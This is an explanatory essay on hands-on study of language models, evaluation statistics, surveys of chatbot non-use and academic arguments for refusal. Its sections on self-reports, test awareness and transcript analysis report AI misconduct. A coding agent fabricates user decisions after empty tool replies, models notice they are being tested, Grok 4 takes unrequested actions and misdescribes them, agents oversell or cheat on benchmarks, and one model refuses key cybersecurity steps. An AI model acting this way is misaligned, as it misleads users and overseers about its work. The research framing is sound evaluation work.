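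Another commenter proposed that when a model puts into words an idea the user has only half formed, the user sees the idea, the wording and the connection between them all at once, and this feels deep. Nobody else can have the same experience, because the user has to explain the parts one after another, like explaining a joke. If this is right, a participant's excitement is a poor guide to whether a conversation has anything in it for others, though an outsider's boredom doesn't prove that it was empty.

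A third commenter, who had spent a lot of time on literary criticism of model outputs, agreed that it's easy to overrate them but said that the effect "eventually wore off". They had spent many hours returning to one passage by Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, that sounded insightful, but never got a useful idea from it. They advised insisting that insights be "concrete, specific, and actionable." They also suspected that people who lose their judgement in this way are more vocal than people who don't, which would make the danger look larger than it is.

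The reply isn't entirely reassuring, because someone with warped judgement might also believe they had recovered. The advice is good either way, though "actionable" seems too strict a requirement for a descriptive claim. The claim that goblins appear when the writing is playful is specific enough for a stranger to check, even though it implies no particular action.

Some of the commenters call the more serious cases "AI psychosis", which is a popular label, not a diagnosis. One of them gave a model a name and an anime face, talked to it every day, and within about a week was convinced that something about it was somehow real. Another preferred the term "escapist hypomania" for a state of repeated epiphanies, euphoria and little sleep that lasts a week to a month, and had seen the same thing in people absorbed in role-playing servers and true crime. These accounts come from people who chose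 to post them, and no clinician is involved, so we can't tell from them how common such episodes are, or whether the chats caused them or attracted people who were already becoming unwell. An investigator who thinks her transcripts are more profound than they are has made an error of judgement, which is very different from losing touch with reality.

The model's side of such conversations is easier to test. In one Petri scenario, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood out for how rarely it encouraged a user's delusions. Because the users were simulated, these results give some evidence of how the models respond but don't show how real people fare.

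### Trusting what a model says about itself

A model's statements about what it did are often checkable, and worth checking. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which a coding agent was supposed to interview the user and record the user's decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each question, saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary headed "Decisions Captured". The user wondered where the answers had come from. A reader with only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it, but the record of tool calls shows the empty replies.

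Someone with only a chat window has no such record for checking a model's statements about its inner states. One of Salamon's Qwen instances kept getting into loops of worry that it was "performing". After she gave it a written exercise for turning a negative preference into a positive one, it reported much less of this worry, and phrases such as "I notice I notice I notice" disappeared from its responses. Other people could confirm that the loops disappeared, whatever they think of the report, but a different exercise, or a paragraph about the weather, might have broken the loop just as well. An investigator can ask for the same self-report in many fresh chats to see whether it is stable, and she can use it to predict the model's other behaviour. For example, a model that says it dislikes repetitive tasks should choose another task more often when she offers it one without mentioning preferences.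 Even if it does, it may have learned both the statement and the choice from the same training text, so a successful prediction makes the report informative but doesn't show that the model feels anything.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and tests can contain accidental clues. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm's error messages showed full file paths, which included a folder named "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later, by analysing the transcripts.

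Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two ways to make models less likely to recognize that they were being tested. A classifier flagged implausible messages from the auditor for rewriting, and staff revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places and making the temptations less obvious. The rate at which Claude models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 47.3% with both. About half of the stated suspicion remained even with both, and nobody knows how much suspicion goes unstated.

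After the changes, several models seemed less inclined to take drastic action on their own initiative. When Anthropic's staff read the transcripts, they found that the temptations to do so now came later and among more mundane material, and that some models had missed or ignored them. This was a likelier explanation than an improvement in the models' behaviour.

In later work from its fellows programme, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. It measured success by how often a model judged an audit more realistic than a genuine transcript, so 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. In audits for cheating, the figure rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, perhaps because the models' suspicions had never affected this behaviour much, or because the audits were still too artificial to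 show a difference. The realism figures may also be unreliable, because the verdict can depend on which transcript the comparing model sees first.

Someone chatting with a model can at least avoid calling the conversation an experiment and give the model tasks she really needs done. She can also read records of ordinary use, which contain no test for the model to detect. Transluce, a research laboratory, did this with 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from its own staff. It looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better verified than it is, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of the staff sessions. The rates differ so much between the two groups of users that neither can be taken as the rate for coding agents in general.

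### From a hunch to a test

Salamon's stories are a useful example of how to go further, because the observation is interesting and the explanation is open. Someone testing it would first save the original conversations in full, with the model's exact name, the date and the settings. She would then write down a prediction that could turn out to be false. "The main character will have a skill that nobody around them uses" is a better prediction than "The stories will express longing", because a sympathetic reader can find longing in almost any story. She should also fix the number of stories in advance and exclude the ones that gave her the idea, since they are certain to fit. Academics can register such a plan publicly before they start. For an afternoon's work, a dated note to a friend would serve much the same purpose.

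She requests each story in a fresh chat, with memory off and no introspective exercises beforehand, and writes at least ten differently worded requests. If the theme of unused skills disappears under these conditions, the exercises or the original wording probably produced it. If it persists, she needs to compare the stories with human-written ones of similar length, to see whether the theme is common in short stories, and with stories from other developers' models, to see whether it is peculiar to Claude and Qwen. She could also ask for a comic sketch or an adventure, where the theme has less reason to appear.

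Well-chosen controls can change how a result is interpreted. Anthropic's tests on reporting wrongdoing included cases in which the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models sometimes tried to report these too. This suggests that the reports, which might otherwise have looked like the product of moral reasoning, were partly a response to a familiar kind of story, in which an employee finds a secret memo and is expected to report it.

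Someone who doesn't know where each story came from should then decide which stories contain an unused skill. A helper can remove the model names and prompts and shuffle the stories, so that two people can mark each one independently. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Gringras and Salahshoor had two people label several features of AI papers, and got a kappa of 0.767 on whether the conclusions were favourable. A model used as a coder can also be inconsistent. When Gringras and Salahshoor ran theirs twice at temperature zero, it gave the same answer only 88.7% of the time on whether an abstract was about AI in general or a particular system.

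Finally, she publishes all the transcripts, including the dull ones, along with the prompts and the coding rules. The US standards agency NIST recommends that evaluators share their transcripts so that other people can find problems the evaluators missed and confirm that conditions were consistent.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose that four of the first five stories contain an unused skill. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that count, runs from about 28% to 99%. If one of the five gave her the idea, it shouldn't count as a test of that idea. That leaves three out of four, and the interval then starts at about 19%. Five chats can show little more than that something happens more than occasionally.

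Suppose she collects 200 stories and finds the theme in 62 of them, or 31%. The interval is now about 25% to 38%, if the stories are independent. They aren't if she wrote ten requests and used each 20 times, because stories that answer the same request tend to be alike. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. At ρ = 0, the wording of the request makes no difference. At ρ = 1, the stories from each request either all have the theme or all lack it, so the 200 stories contain no more information than ten.

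With m stories per request, the design effect shows how many times too large the apparent sample is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing 200 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 69, and the interval widens to about 21–43%. Even a correlation of 0.1 implies that the true rates for the individual wordings have a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points, so one request might produce the theme in 16% of stories and another in 46%.

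More repeats won't solve this. With ten wordings and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 100, even if she collects a million stories. Writing more requests works much better. If she writes 100 requests and uses each twice, the design effect is 1.1, the effective sample is about 182, and the interval returns to about 25% to 38% with the same number of stories. In practice, she has to estimate ρ from her own results, and ten wordings give only a rough estimate.

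The comparison with human stories needs the same care. If 50 of 200 human stories have the theme, the rate is 31% for the models and 25% for people. Even if all the stories are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points, so she couldn't say that the models write about unused skills more than people do.

Not seeing a behaviour is also weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. If a behaviour doesn't occur in 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, since a behaviour that common would fail to appear in 20 runs about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a single case.

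### Reading transcripts by machine

Human readers can get through a few hundred short stories, but agent transcripts are often too long and numerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's evaluations generate thousands of transcripts, each the equivalent of dozens of pages.

Dubois and colleagues, from the institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommend reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything. They suggest a sample that includes short and long attempts, passes and failures, and oddities such as a suspiciously quick success. They add that patterns found this way aren't rigorous evidence until someone has tested them systematically.

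In the researchers' own example, a model performed unexpectedly badly on 40 cybersecurity tasks. Reading the low-scoring attempts showed that it sometimes declined to take a key step, calling it "too dangerous", or stopped halfway, so the low score partly reflected reluctance. To see how often this happened, the researchers searched for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because the models refused in many ways, some without using any of those words. The researchers concluded that they needed a language model to read the attempts.

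Several tools now support this. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, makes *Inspect Scout*, which it worked on with the institute. The tool runs such searches over thousands of transcripts and compares the results with examples that people have labelled. Transluce offers a similar system, Docent, which its developers use to find corrupted tasks, faults in the harness and unexpected behaviour.

A model that reads transcripts makes mistakes, and for rare behaviours the mistakes can outnumber the findings. The model coder that Gringras and Salahshoor used caught about 75% of the abstracts that human coders had marked as being about AI in general, and correctly passed over about 96% of the rest. Suppose a reader with the same accuracy goes through 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain some misbehaviour. It finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 39 of the other 980, so most of its 54 alarms are false.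 An investigator who knows both accuracy figures can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (0.054 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.96 − 1) ≈ 2%

But if the 96% is really 95%, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. Few people will have labelled enough examples to tell 95% from 96%, so somebody has to check the flagged cases.

To address this problem, Transluce's staff wrote a detailed rubric with worked examples, ran it on 100 random sessions, and rewrote it after checking the cases marked as severe. They then had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent from each severe case before deciding whether the verdict should stand, and reviewed the disagreements themselves. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first model missed. At CAISI, which is part of NIST, people confirmed every reported instance of agents cheating on benchmarks, but NIST warns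 that its tool may have overlooked others.

Petri automates the conversation as well as the reading of transcripts. In its first published trial, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, because a judge might favour models from its own family, and Anthropic found slight evidence that this happened. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were roughly tied as the best behaved, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived simulated users at worrying rates. The January 2026 update used 181 scenarios and newer models. In its transcripts, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

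Newer models have since replaced most of these. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, many of which don't try to bring out the behaviour in question, so they were never estimates of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models and for deciding which transcripts to read. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a test that ranks its own models against competitors'. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred the project in May, giving independence from any AI laboratory as its reason.

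### What to report

Even a careful study is hard to use if readers can't tell what it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they developed from their audit of academic papers on language models. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four blocks.

| Block | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Model identification | 1. Exact model version; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of access or testing |
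| Tier and comparison | 4. Tier within the model family, and why they chose it; 5. whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in common use or one tier; 6. what they compared the model with, including versions |
| Configuration | 7. Whether reasoning was on; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and retrieval; 10. scaffolding, agent framework and multi-turn structure; 11. prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs per item; 13. whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with suitable caveats |

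A tier is a size or price level, such as a developer's flagship model or its cheaper "mini" version. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they fail items 1, 5 or 7, which they call the Core 3. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead makes items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. For hands-on study, the date seems at least as important as the Core 3, because someone using a chat app often can't find the exact version.

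The checklist is designed for studies of what models can do, and it is still open to comment and revision. Its item titles don't mention several things a reader would need from a study like the one of the stories, including the full transcripts, who coded them, whether the coders knew the source, and which conversations took place before the investigator wrote down her prediction.

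## Why do many people and academics not use language models?

In February 2026, 51% of American adults said they did not use chatbots at all, 25% said they used them several times a week or less, and 24% said they used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the survey sampled 5,119 adults and that roughly a third of adults used chatbots two years earlier. But Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the figures from the two years aren't strictly comparable.

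### How common non-use is

Other American surveys find fewer non-users, partly because their questions are broader. NORC (2026), a research organisation, asked whether people had ever used AI. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports how often people use "AI" in daily life, which some respondents may take to include a voice assistant or a summary above their search results. Gallup asks workers about AI in their jobs and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026). Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's latest results.

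| Survey | Date and group | What counts as non-use | Non-users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, US adults | Doesn't use chatbots | 51% | 24% |
| NORC | November 2025, US public | Has never used AI | 38% | 21% (personal life) |
| Verasight | July 2026, US adults | Never uses AI in daily life | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| Gallup, from Semafor | April–June 2026, US workers | Uses AI at work less than a few times a year | 48% | 15% |

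The three surveys of the general public put daily use at between a fifth and a quarter of people, but their figures for non-use range from about a quarter to a half. The difference is mostly due to people who barely use the tools, such as someone who tried ChatGPT once and forgot about it, and there are probably a lot of them. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 61% of people in six countries, including Argentina, Japan and the UK, had used a tool such as ChatGPT at some point, but only 34% used one weekly.

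Companies' own figures also count these light users, since someone who asks for a recipe every Sunday is a weekly user. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites usage logs showing that ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by the middle of 2025. That figure shows that light use is widespread, but it doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the answers. Good Morning America lists searching for information, doing tasks for work and having fun among the most common uses in the Pew survey. A person can do all three for years without wondering why the model answers as it does.

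### Differences between groups

Older people are much less likely to use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 34% of people aged 30 to 49 use them daily, compared with 7% of people aged 65 and over. Pew also found that about three quarters of the older group never use them. Younger adults use chatbots more even though the same survey found them deeply sceptical of AI too. Many people evidently use a technology that they expect to do harm, so disapproval can't fully explain why others don't use it.

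The evidence on sex differences is mixed. Men and women used chatbots at about the same rate in Pew's data. But Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college, in the winter of 2024–25 and found that 88.7% of the men and 78.4% of the women used AI for their studies. The gap was wider for frequent use. They also cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which men were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI. The Pew survey is newer and covers all ages, so the gap may have narrowed, or it may persist mainly among students and in certain kinds of work.

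At Middlebury, a student's subject predicted AI use better than anything else. About 87% of natural science students used AI, compared with 54% of literature students. This is unfortunate for hands-on study of language models, which depends on close reading, because the students with the most practice at close reading were the least likely to use AI.

There is less evidence about income. Students from private and public high schools, a rough proxy for family wealth, differed by only about four points at Middlebury, and chance could explain that. Scientists and programmers rarely mention cost as a reason for not using the tools. But these people have university places or professional jobs, so we can't infer from their answers how much the price of a monthly subscription matters to poorer households.

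### The reasons people give

North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) quotes Michael Bingham, a Methodist pastor in Florida, who asked a chatbot about the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury and got what he called "gibberish". He also says he would never ask a "soulless" machine to help with his sermons. A good answer about Anselm might resolve his complaint about quality, but he would still object to using a machine for sermons.

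Surveys of people's reasons cover using models for work, such as writing code or preparing lectures, and not willingness to study them, so they offer only indirect evidence about hands-on study. The closest evidence in these surveys comes from a few French academics who wrote, under "other", that they taught about generative AI or did research on it.

For *L'auto-efficacité numérique comme fondement d'un cadre d'usage des IA génératives*, Tali Otmani (2026) surveyed 265 academics, whom she reached through professional networks between February 2024 and July 2025. In her sample, 35.8% used generative AI in their work and 41.1% didn't, mainly because they didn't know the tools or lacked time, training or an occasion to try them. Several said they meant to learn, or that they saw the value for teaching but hadn't got round to it.

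The remaining 23.0% had decided against the tools. Tali Otmani calls them critical resisters, but the group includes people who saw no use for generative AI as well as those who objected to its energy consumption or didn't trust its answers. The figure therefore probably overstates how many refused on principle. The reasons non-users chose most often were that they saw no benefit (30.0%) and that they thought the tools unsuited to their discipline (27.1%).

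She also asked how confident the academics felt about using digital tools to teach and assess students. Of the 33 people with low confidence in every area, 25 were in the group that hadn't got round to using generative AI, and only three were resisters. This counts against the idea that people reject the tools to hide a lack of skill. Users were the most confident, though using the tools may have made them so.

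Lack of skill or time was also the most common reason in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 204 software practitioners in 38 countries, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts. About 80% of the sample used generative AI, and only 38 non-users gave reasons. Of these, 23% cited lack of skill or time, 21% had no need for the tools, and 19% said the tools weren't good enough. Those shares are about nine, eight and seven people, so "no need" could have come first if one person had answered differently. The paper reports an interval of 22.93% to 23.74% for the leading reason, which is far too narrow, since an ordinary 95% interval for nine people out of 38 runs from about 13% to 39%.

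Scientists who program gave a different set of answers to O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. The researchers invited people through mailing lists, online communities and an email to research staff at the University of Michigan, and analysed 868 responses from the summer of 2025. Nearly all came from the United States, and graduate students were the largest group. About a quarter of the sample did not regularly program with generative AI, and 210 people explained why in their own words. An explanation could count under several headings:

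- 45 people wanted to rely on their own skills or feared that they would never develop them;
- 45 had ethical objections;
- 42 had no need for the tools;
- 41 found that the tools saved no time;
- 40 found them inaccurate or expected them to be.

Unfamiliarity came up only 19 times, and lack of time to learn a new tool nine times. These scientists could already program, so they probably found the tools less daunting than many of the French academics did. The two studies also asked the question differently. Tali Otmani offered a list to choose from, while O'Brien and colleagues had respondents write their own answers.

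Some reasons for not using language models hardly apply to studying them, such as the wish to rely on one's own skills. One scientist wrote, "I prefer to understand the code I am writing". That is a sensible reason for a student not to let a model write her analysis. But she could solve a problem herself, then give it to a model and look for mistakes, without losing any practice. Curious people who don't need generated code could do the same.

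Disappointment with language models is a weaker reason to avoid them now than it was when people wrote these answers. One scientist recalled that ChatGPT had once called a function that didn't exist, and added, "I wasted hours figuring out what the heck was going on." The complaint was fair, but it was about a model from 2025 or earlier. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask which version people had tried or whether they had paid for it. Even among the users, only 17 of 609 gave Claude Code or Cursor as their main tool. Harnesses like these let a model run its code and see the error, but most of the users were working in a browser. Someone who gave up on a free chatbot two years ago knows very little about current models.

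The ethical objections in the same survey were mainly about the environment (25 people) and the conduct of AI companies (24). Some respondents called the training of models theft. These objections apply to studying a model as well as to working with one, because an investigator also sends prompts to a company's servers. She could instead run downloaded weights on her own computer, but that wouldn't address objections to how the model was trained. Only 45 people, about 5% of the whole sample, had any ethical concern, and some of them may also have had other reasons for not using models.

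*Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 volunteers at one British university in June and July 2025, of whom 148 were academics and the rest professional staff. Respondents each chose the three main barriers to using generative AI in their teaching or other work. They included people who already used the tools, so the answers are not strictly reasons for non-use. Ethical barriers were the most prominent kind among academics, especially outside science and engineering. These included cheating by students and the loss of human contact in teaching. A lecturer who worries that students will cheat has grounds for keeping models out of her course, but she also has a strong reason to test a model on her own essay questions.

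Professional staff were more likely than academics to choose institutional barriers over cultural ones, such as a preference for traditional teaching, with odds about 2.2 times as high. But a person's role explained only a small part of the variation in the answers.

The staff could also describe barriers in their own words. Yang and colleagues sorted these comments with software and had a language model label the groups, so the sizes are approximate. The largest group, 21 comments, rejected generative AI outright. Another 20 complained that Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool the university allowed. Academics who follow this rule can learn a lot about Copilot, but they can't compare it with Claude or remove Microsoft's instructions to see what the underlying model does. Nine more comments came from people who weren't sure what the university permitted.

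Rules strongly affect students too. At Middlebury, an explicit ban reduced the share of students who said they would use AI by 39 percentage points. However, 19.2% of the students misunderstood the rules. Only 10.0% knew that the college provided premium AI tools, so some may have been judging AI by a free version when they had access to a better one.

Other people's disapproval is harder to measure. Yang et al. listed resistance from colleagues among the barriers, and some written comments mentioned students' distrust of teachers who use AI. A lecturer in a department where people sneer at chatbots may avoid them, or may use one at home and deny it in a survey. If many academics hide their use, surveys overstate non-use, but these figures don't show by how much.

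### Reasons that surveys rarely catch

Anna Salamon, whose experiments with Claude and Qwen produced the stories about unused skills, took no real interest in language models for several years, even though they were "perhaps one minute of inconvenience away". The reasons she gives in *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* are mostly emotional or moral, and don't fit easily into the categories used in the workplace surveys.

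The first was a fear of AI in general, which made Salamon panic and stop when she tried to do something with it. She still considers the danger extreme, but she has concluded that it will unfold too slowly for an instinct to fight or run away to help.

Salamon was also uneasy about the models themselves. They might be conscious, and if so they were working without freedom or pay. She felt worse because she was supposed not to free them, in case they killed everyone. Her worry is about harm to the model, whereas the scientists who worried about energy use and copyright were mostly concerned with harm to the world outside it. It is at least as strong a reason not to study models as not to use them, since an investigator may put a model through hours of tasks just to watch what it does. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the worry is justified without examining models in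 some way. Salamon still thinks the ethical problem is real, but has gone ahead anyway.

She also didn't know how, in practice, to treat a model as something that might be a person without becoming unsettled herself. Her concern had some basis. A commenter on her post had set out to see whether they could come to feel that something about a model was real, and within about a week they did.

Her last reason was the assistant's tone. An early version of ChatGPT sounded to her like a "corporate customer service representative", and the rhythm of its sentences stuck in her head and made her "hate everything." She still dislikes the tone, but newer models sound less formulaic, and she has become better at getting them to avoid it. People put off by this style may not find it in another model, or in the same model with different instructions.

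Salamon also found the technical work much easier than she had expected. She understands the basics of computing but is not good at installing software, and used to ask friends to do it for her. In 2026 she asked Claude instead. In under an hour, she had access to the API on a remote server and a program that let two instances of Claude send each other messages. If her experience is typical, lack of skill, which ranked first among the software practitioners' reasons, is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. People who avoid models for that reason are unlikely to find this out, because the easiest way to do so is to ask a model for help.

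This is only one account, and she moves in circles where many people expect AI to be catastrophic, so her fear may be unusual. But the surveys could easily have missed people like her even if they were common. She seems to have given models occasional tasks in the years before she became interested in them, so many questionnaires would have counted her as a user. Giray and colleagues asked for reasons only from people who said they didn't use the tools, and O'Brien and colleagues only from people who had never tried them or had given up. Neither team asked users why they had never looked at a model more closely.

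## What is the case for refusing to use them on principle?

Surveys record ethical objections as a ticked box or a short comment. Some academics who refuse to use language models have argued their case at much greater length, and they want universities to act on it.

On 27 June 2025, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University, and about 30 colleagues published *Open brief* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities. They want universities to keep AI out of their own software, ban it from student assignments as they ban essay mills, stop repeating the industry's claims, and let staff apply these standards in their own teaching and research. They also want critical discussion of AI that companies don't pay for. By January 2026 the letter had 1,393 signatures, 1,307 of them verified. The signatories include professors of computer science, but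 also students, a career coach and a software developer, so the total doesn't show how many academics agree.

### The argument against uncritical adoption

That September, Guest and 17 colleagues, most of whom had signed the letter, set out the reasoning in a preprint, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). They begin with history, arguing that scientists went along with tobacco, the combustion engine and social media, and came to regret it. In Radboud University's *‘Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary’*, Guest points out that the tobacco industry long used university research it had subsidised to claim its products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI, which could distort it in the same way. The parallel is a good reason to distrust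 industry-funded findings, but showing that AI is harmful takes separate evidence, as it did for tobacco.

They also complain that nobody consulted staff or students. Microsoft bundles a chatbot with Office, and updates install it automatically. Rejecting AI in teaching or research is "not considered a valid position".

The 2026 version, published in *Digital Culture and Education*, focuses more on language. Guest and colleagues argue that companies use phrases such as "generative AI" to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. They also reject several assumptions they attribute to the industry: that everyone must embrace the future, that this wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that students are all cheating or all need AI. They do not object to AI as an academic field, which the letter's signatories think is the term's proper meaning.

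Scientific integrity is central to their case. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the paper, lists the five principles it applies: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. A researcher who relies on a closed commercial model can't fully explain how it produced her text, and she depends on a company that may change it. Guest and van Rooij go further in a separate paper for psychologists and call contemporary AI "research misconduct". Schimmack recounts their argument in *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025): a model's invented facts resemble fabrication, and text patched together from other people's writing resembles plagiarism.

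The argument about learning is probably the strongest. According to the letter, higher education is meant to teach people to recognise and deal with problems that nobody has solved yet, not to solve problems as quickly as possible. Guest fears that students who learn through automation, without finding out how and why things work, will be helpless when something breaks. This argument would hold even if models wrote perfect essays, because students would then have even less reason to practise.

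A final objection is that making and running the models does harm, through the energy they consume, the use of writers' work without permission, and the treatment of workers. The letter cites a 2023 *Time* investigation, which reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

### Bender on form and meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has a theory of why fluent text from a model deserves less trust than it gets. She developed it with Alexander Koller in 2020, a year before she and others published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave language models the nickname in its title. Her lecture slides, *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), set out the steps of the theory.

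Bender argues that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. She defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, the communicative intent, which is what a person wants to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it in its context. A model trained only on text has seen a vast number of expressions but never the intents they go with, so in her view it cannot learn how the two are related.

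Bender's main illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns which of their messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. When the other islander announces that she has built a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea! Great job!" Later the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with only a stick. Bender took the octopus's replies to this message, including "You're not going to get away with this!", from a demonstration of GPT-2.

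A second example replaces the octopus with a person who speaks no Thai, locked in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food. Someone has removed every book that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. All the strategies Bender can think of for learning Thai there rely on outside knowledge, such as recognising the translation of a novel one already knows. Similarly, babies learn a language from people who attend to the same things they do, not from television or radio alone.

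Current chatbots give practical advice when asked the bear question, so Bender's most memorable example no longer separates the octopus from the islander. This doesn't refute her argument, because people have written a lot about surviving bears and a model can imitate that writing. But her conclusion was about models exposed to form alone, and it's less clear that current models fit that description. Developers train many of them on images as well, and reward them when their code runs, which gives them some contact with things outside text.

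The practical part of her argument holds up better. Bender says the octopus's replies seem meaningful because the reader makes sense of them, as people do with any fluent text. Nobody is accountable for the words. She therefore opposes using models to look up information, and considers a system that is right 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is right 70% of the time, presumably because people stop checking. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this objection until models are so reliable that checking is pointless.

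Bender's position is less absolute than people often assume. Her slides list some possibly acceptable uses, including conversation practice for language learners and characters in games, provided the developer treated its workers fairly and didn't steal its data. She then asks whether even these uses justify the environmental and social harm. By February 2026, in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she was urging humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and scholarship.

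### Refusal in writing studies

Writing teachers in the United States have made refusal close to a professional policy. In November 2024, Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre (2024) announced an online guide that bases refusal on ten premises about writing and technology. Their definition of refusal, which Hult (2025) circulated to a mailing list for education researchers, covers the range of ways people deliberately choose not to use generative AI, "when and where we are able to do so". That qualification allows for teachers whose employers give them little choice.

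On 6 March 2026, members of the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), a professional association, declared that writing teachers and their students have a right not to "sign up for, prompt, or otherwise use" generative AI in their courses. Several of the reasons in CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) are specific to writing. One is that models push everyone towards the same standard English, which conflicts with the association's 1974 resolution on students' right to their own language. Members also oppose treating students as suspects, so the resolution includes a warning against policing and punishing AI use. The Dutch signatories also write that teachers shouldn't have to play police officer, but they want a ban on AI in assignments, which somebody would have to enforce.

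*The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) objects to the word "rights" because teachers already choose their tools, and academic freedom protects a decision to use AI as much as a decision to avoid it. It argues that if AI harms learning, the case against it should rest on evidence about learning, because people can dispute evidence but can only respect or violate a right. The post also questions whether teachers are being forced to use AI. It cites a survey in which 15% of faculty reported that their institution mandated AI use, while 81% had to use teaching platforms with built-in AI features. The second figure partly supports Guest's complaint about consent, though a person can use such a platform without ever prompting its chatbot.

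Some professors within the field raise a different objection. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* accepts many of the concerns but calls resistance unrealistic because students and office workers have already adopted the tools. Guest and colleagues dispute this claim of inevitability, and widespread use doesn't show that people should use the tools. The piece also sorts critics' arguments under headings such as "Denial", "Anger" and "Depression", as if they were stages of grief, which doesn't answer them.

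### Critical and uncritical use

In *Against the “Against”*, Schimmack mainly objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. He agrees that researchers shouldn't accept a model's output as a finished product. But he trains his students to question a model about competing theories, and he thinks AI can help people learn statistics or get a first grasp of a difficult text before they read the original. As a non-native speaker, he uses AI to polish his English so that reviewers judge his ideas instead of his fluency. He discloses that he wrote the reply with ChatGPT.

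The charge is partly fair. Both the paper and the letter have "uncritical" in their titles, which implies that critical use exists. But the letter's signatories describe the models as useless to them as well as harmful, and their demand about assignments makes no exception for careful users. However, Schimmack offers no measurements showing that his students learn more. His distinction also doesn't answer the objections about energy, labour and copyright, since careful users send their prompts to the same companies as everyone else.

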